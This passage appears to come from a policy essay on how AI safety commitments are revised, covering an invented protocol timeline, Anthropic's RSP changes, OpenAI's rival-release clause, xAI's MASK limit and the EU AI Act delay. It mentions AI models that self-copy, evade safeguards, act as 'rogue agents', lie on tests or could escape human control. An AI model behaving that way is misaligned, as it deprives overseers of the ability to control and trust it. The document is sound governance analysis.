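| 8 March | 7 | The safety director, who works for no member, issues a 90-day emergency rule: any model that completes all ten must also face a network with active defenders, and its developer must monitor all use for intrusions |
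| 19 April | 49 | The standing scientific panel reports and proposes a harder test |
| 3 May | 63 | Two weeks of public comment end |
| 24 May | 84 | Members vote seven to two for the new test; they needed six votes |
| 6 June | 97 | The emergency rule lapses at midnight |
| 7 June | 98 | The new test becomes compulsory for every new model |
| 6 September | 189 | Developers finish retesting models that were already on sale |

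The two members that voted against the test still have to use it. Leaving the protocol requires six months' notice, because the vote would mean little if members could leave immediately. The notice period keeps the two members bound for about two more major releases.

Replacing the failed test with a permanent one takes 14 weeks, longer than the ten weeks between one company's major models. Nine developers working at that pace would release 12 or 13 models during those 14 weeks, but only about one in the first week, before the emergency rule takes effect. The emergency rule therefore covers most of the models released before the permanent test is ready, even though it is cruder than that test.

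Other procedures would have taken much longer to replace the test:

| Procedure | Time until the new rule binds | Further releases by one company |
|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 98 days | 1 |
| Montreal Protocol's timing for an adjustment | 474 days | 6 |
| California's yearly review, followed by a new law | 672 days | 9 |
| Shortest tacit acceptance under SOLAS | 780 days | 11 |

The Montreal and shipping figures assume that the panel still reports on 19 April and that members then give six months' notice of the vote. The Montreal figure adds the eight months that the 1995 adjustment took. The Californian figure assumes that the state recommends a change on 1 January 2028 and that a law passed that year takes effect a year later, though legislators could act sooner. The comparison is a little unfair to the shipping rules, where two years' notice is reasonable because ships take years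 to build and sail for decades.

The invented calendar also works only if the vote passes. Suppose only five members had supported the new test. If the emergency rule lapsed anyway, opponents could win by stalling. If it continued indefinitely, the safety director could make permanent rules without a vote. A compromise would be a single 45-day extension, available only if the panel confirmed that the danger remained, with a second vote before it ended.

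Members could still save time, mostly by shortening the panel's six weeks of work. If the panel kept a harder test in reserve and had already tried it on existing models, it might report in two weeks. The new test would then become binding after 70 days, just as the next major model was due.

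## Telling an improvement from a weakening

If a group of developers can replace a failed safety test in 70 days, it can also drop a good one that quickly. Companies usually present a revision as an improvement, and most revisions do improve something, so the announcement is a poor guide to whether the rules have become weaker overall. A reader learns more by comparing the old and new texts.

### Five questions about a revision

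1. What did each old duty require, and what does the new text require in its place?
2. What evidence does the company give for the change, and can outsiders check it?
3. Who approved the change, and could they have refused?
4. Did it come just before a release that the old text might have delayed?
5. Did any duty become vaguer, or start to depend on what rivals do?

The invented clause on biological weapons forbids releasing a model until filters block at least 99 per cent of test requests. Suppose the company changes this to "we will apply robust filters, taking account of industry practice", and adds a yearly report and a new committee. The revision adds two duties and removes one, but the one it removes was the only duty that could have stopped the release of a dangerous model. Readers should therefore weigh duties by what they would prevent instead of counting them.

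Suspicious timing is a reason to demand better evidence, but it does not prove bad faith. A company often discovers that a rule is badly written only when a model comes close to breaking it.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine published versions of the framework, five of them from 2026. The first, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

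Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but loosened several other rules. Anthropic could now wait six months between tests of its models instead of three. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help now triggered only more tests, where before it had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the level it considered dangerous, because nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. It tightened the policy in other places, adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research and new reports on capabilities and safeguards.

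The evidence for these changes came from Anthropic's own experience. The company said that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed four shortfalls, including finishing its latest round of tests three days late. Doubling the interval after missing it by three days looks bad, although a company that wanted to hide something would have been unlikely to disclose the delay. Outsiders could not check whether the less frequent tests were better.

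The revision of May 2025 changed little more than a footnote. Anthropic's security standard for dangerous models had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of outsiders getting past its filters. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

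### What happened to the commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the current one.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy it | Anthropic will delay it only in certain competitive situations | Weaker, and conditional on rivals |
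| Safeguards for future models | A required standard for each capability threshold | A "strong argument" for safety, recommended to the whole industry | Vaguer |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months | Stronger |
| Outside review | Advice from experts | Full public review of some reports | Stronger |

Anthropic can now have to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, and it must delay until it is as careful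 as they are. Neither duty applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

Anthropic justifies this by arguing that the total danger depends on all developers, and that if it stopped alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also found that long lists of required controls for future models were too rigid. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

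Critics also use Karnofsky's account. Gallagher quotes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Mowshowitz makes the more personal complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

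Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a forecast. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult", so the old text was close to taking effect. Version 3.0 does badly on the fourth and fifth questions. Its argument about rivals is serious, but it is at least as good a reason to ask for a common rule as to drop the company's own.

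Anthropic has since paused twice without being required to. It stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

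Anthropic can cite these pauses as evidence that it acted cautiously with no rule forcing it to, and it had said in version 3.1 that it remained free to do so. Critics can reply that if Anthropic could pause alone in November, it could have kept its promise in February. Both pauses were also partial and cost the company far less than the open-ended halt that the old policy might have required. The important difference for a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic is that the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

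### What the roadmap and the risk reports added

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but does not treat them as binding. It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has failed to reach them, and it keeps the original wording of old goals so readers can compare the versions.

One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method of getting past its own biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October 2026. The goal's format is good because it includes a comparison and a date. But Anthropic judged its own success, and it had set the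 goal at a level it was moderately confident of reaching.

Outsiders have learned things from the risk reports that they probably would not have learned otherwise. The August report included information that a company would have left out if it only wanted to look safe. In it, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had failed to notice, and reassessed the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

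Reports do not replace a duty to stop. Readers and outside reviewers can complain about an alarming passage, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the model goes ahead. In April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its board, gained the power to request an outside review. The trust had not used that power by August, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

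### A threshold that moved before Anthropic crossed it

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research twice in the five months after the rewrite. The February wording could mean either that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the rate of progress. In April Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is usually harder to reach because doubling productivity does not always double progress. If capability inputs normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means they grow 81-fold in a year, as much as in two normal years.

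In July Anthropic also stopped counting one more case as crossing the threshold. In this case, AI makes research far faster, but other factors slow it down by the same amount, so progress continues at a steady rate. Anthropic excluded it because it wants to detect a loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and a steady rate is not good evidence of one.

Both changes made the threshold harder to cross on at least one reading of the earlier text. Anthropic described the April changes as minor on its policy page, but the changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold, which a reader who relied on the policy page's summary would have missed.

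The threshold still took effect. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. This is compatible with the filing, which concerned a trend rather than a single model. The declaration is good evidence that Anthropic had not rewritten the threshold to make it unreachable.

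The consequences of crossing the threshold had already changed, though, and someone who checked only whether the threshold had moved would have missed this larger change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed the required safeguards before it could continue. Under version 3.4, it carries out its own plans, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats. It recommends that the industry as a whole have security strong enough to resist leading state hackers, but it does not promise to provide that alone.

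### OpenAI's 2025 framework and its rival-release clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The change is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had scored risk after applying safeguards, so the old rule also allowed the release of a capable model if its safeguards lowered the score enough. OpenAI now judges capability and safeguards separately, which makes it easier to see whether a release depends on a weak model or on strong safeguards.

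OpenAI also narrowed the framework's scope when it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and left it to its usage rules and other policies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to focus more sharply on the most important risks, strengthen the requirements for reducing them and give clearer guidance on how it makes decisions.

Experts disagreed about OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that some praised its clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published at the time, credits the new version with covering misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, which the old one barely mentioned. But it objects that OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked, so in practice the text "isn't much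 of a commitment". Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the revision came right before the release of o3, then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model.

The most disputed addition concerns rivals. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. OpenAI must also confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

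The argument for the clause is that strict filters achieve little once the same help is available elsewhere. How much they still achieve depends on whether attackers can switch to another model. In an invented example, a thousand people each try once to get dangerous help. A rival's filters stop 80 per cent of requests, and OpenAI considers lowering the share its own filters stop from 99 to 85 per cent. Attackers who can choose between the two models use the rival's.

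| Attackers who can use either model | Successes with OpenAI at 99% | Successes with OpenAI at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 of them | 105 | 175 |

The change makes no difference if every attacker can switch, but if only half can, successful attacks rise by two-thirds. In that case the condition on overall risk should forbid the change, even though OpenAI's filters would still be better than the rival's. OpenAI would have to estimate how many attackers can switch, and it would have a commercial interest in a high estimate. The clause would be safer if an outsider made that estimate and the old requirement returned automatically after, say, 90 days.

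OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's conditional duties both depend on what competitors do, but they have different defaults when that is unknown. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until it can show that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it can show that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. OpenAI's default is better for a shared protocol because the safeguards still apply under uncertainty.

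### Weakening a rule without editing it

A company can also reduce a duty by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" cyber capability. Critics argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the duty applied only to models that could also act alone over long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Gallagher reports that two outside analysts found no ambiguity, and that no independent body could settle the question before the release.

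xAI offers a clearer case because its rule contained a number. It had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models. If the published rule contained no such exception, the company had in effect written one after seeing the result.

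Companies can also keep separate documents for their own safety policy and for legal compliance. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. OpenAI published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

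Companies have good reasons to keep legal paperwork separate from a technical policy. But if the law covers only the paperwork, and the paperwork is less detailed, a company can weaken the policy without risking a fine. Anyone judging a revision should therefore check which document a regulator can enforce, and compare the versions of that one as well.

### The European Union's postponement

The EU's revision of its AI Act changed when duties begin but left most of the duties in place. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It wanted the rules to start once those standards were available, or on a final date if they still were not. Parliament and the member states chose fixed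 dates instead.

The postponement is now law. The duties for most high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. This delay did not cover the duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

The process compares well with how the companies made their revisions. Anyone could check that the standards were missing, elected bodies voted on the change, and legislators removed a condition that would have left the starting date uncertain. The Commission could also argue that it is unfair to fine companies for not meeting requirements that nobody has yet specified.

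Critics object that a job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 lacks protection that the original law would have provided. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a later start lets more systems qualify. The missing standards justified some delay, but not for duties that companies could have met without them, such as keeping records. A narrower postponement would have left those duties in force.

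### Approval, notice and version histories

Asking someone outside management to approve a revision helps only if that person can refuse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. But both the board and the Trust must approve an individual report if it justifies going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its rivals. It would make sense to require the Trust's consent for any revision that loosens the policy too, since a revision can affect every later model.

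Reasons for a change are most useful when they are published before it takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which can mean no notice. A waiting period gives staff, reviewers and customers time to object, and removes much of the temptation to rewrite a rule for the sake of one model. With major releases about ten weeks apart, a 90-day wait would usually leave the next model under the old rules. A protocol could do this more directly by applying a looser rule only to models whose testing begins after the rule takes effect, and applying stricter rules immediately.

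Version histories make the first of the five questions much easier to answer. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, lists its changes and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of the smaller revisions. Its policy page lists no comparisons for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be unreadable, so the company should publish a table showing whether each old duty was kept, where it was moved or why it was dropped.

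### Rules against backsliding

All of these measures can expose a weakening but don't prevent it, whereas a no-backsliding rule forbids it. The best-developed proposal of this kind for AI is Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for a federal law, published in August 2026. A regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework and update them regularly, and no update could reduce the public's safety margin. The law itself would list the risks that frameworks must cover, including cyberattacks and automated AI research. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove them.

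The blueprint allows looser technical requirements if advances in safety make them possible without reducing the margin. For example, a company could test less often if it used a much better test, but not to save money.

The regulator could exempt some developers without breaking the blueprint's no-backsliding rule. The blueprint covers developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training, and the regulator must adjust the operations threshold as it becomes outdated. If the regulator raised it too far, some developers would no longer have any duties, even though no standard had been lowered. A no-backsliding rule should therefore protect the criteria for who must comply as well as the standards they must meet.

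### Whether a rule should ever loosen

The strongest objection to allowing rules only to tighten is that developers could not remove requirements that prove unnecessary. Anthropic's early policy is a plausible example. It required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself, but the company later concluded that models at that level did not need them. If the policy could only have been tightened, the company would have had to keep spending staff time on those safeguards, possibly at the expense of more serious risks.

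Companies will also promise less if they expect never to be able to withdraw a commitment. Suppose a company values the trust it gains from a new commitment at 10 units and sees a 20 per cent chance that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake. If it can never withdraw, it loses 60 units from a mistake. The average loss is 12, which is more than the 10 it gains, so it doesn't make the commitment. If it can replace a mistaken commitment with something equally protective and lose only 15, the average loss is 3, so it goes ahead. The blueprint could also discourage commitments, because once one developer demonstrates a stronger measure, the regulator may require it of everyone. Some companies would welcome the burden on their rivals, but others would avoid disclosing their best measures.

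One answer is to lock only the common minimum and let companies withdraw promises that go beyond it after public notice. Another is to lock the level of protection rather than the wording, so that members can replace a duty with one that protects at least as well.

The invented biological clause shows how that could work. If filters block 99 per cent of requests, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. Suppose the company wants to lower the block rate to 98 per cent but close any account after three blocked requests. Someone with one account would then have about a 6 per cent chance. The new rule protects better than the old one until an attacker can open 17 accounts, which raises the chance to 64 per cent. Whether the change is a weakening therefore depends on how easily people can open new accounts, which a tester can find out, and not just on the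 drop from 99 to 98 per cent.

A protocol could put the principle like this:

> Members may replace a safety duty only if the independent panel finds, from test results it publishes, that the new duty protects at least as well as the old one. Both duties apply for the first 90 days. If the panel cannot decide, the old duty remains.

The clause also lets members drop a duty without replacing it if doing so would not increase the risk. Whoever wants the change bears the burden of proof, which is appropriate when the risks are severe.

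The clause works less well where nobody can measure protection. Testers can count how many requests get past a filter, but they have no comparable number for the chance that a model will escape human control. The panel would therefore often be unable to decide, and the clause would then work like the strict ratchet it was meant to improve on. The clause also does not help with an extremely expensive duty that provides a little protection, because any cheaper replacement might protect slightly less.

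For such cases, members need a way to openly accept less protection. They could require a larger majority than for other changes, a published estimate from the panel of the added risk, and a date on which the old duty returns unless they vote again. If the rules are in a statute, the legislature makes that decision. Under the blueprint, the law would expire after nine years, so Congress would eventually have to make the decision or let the whole law lapse.
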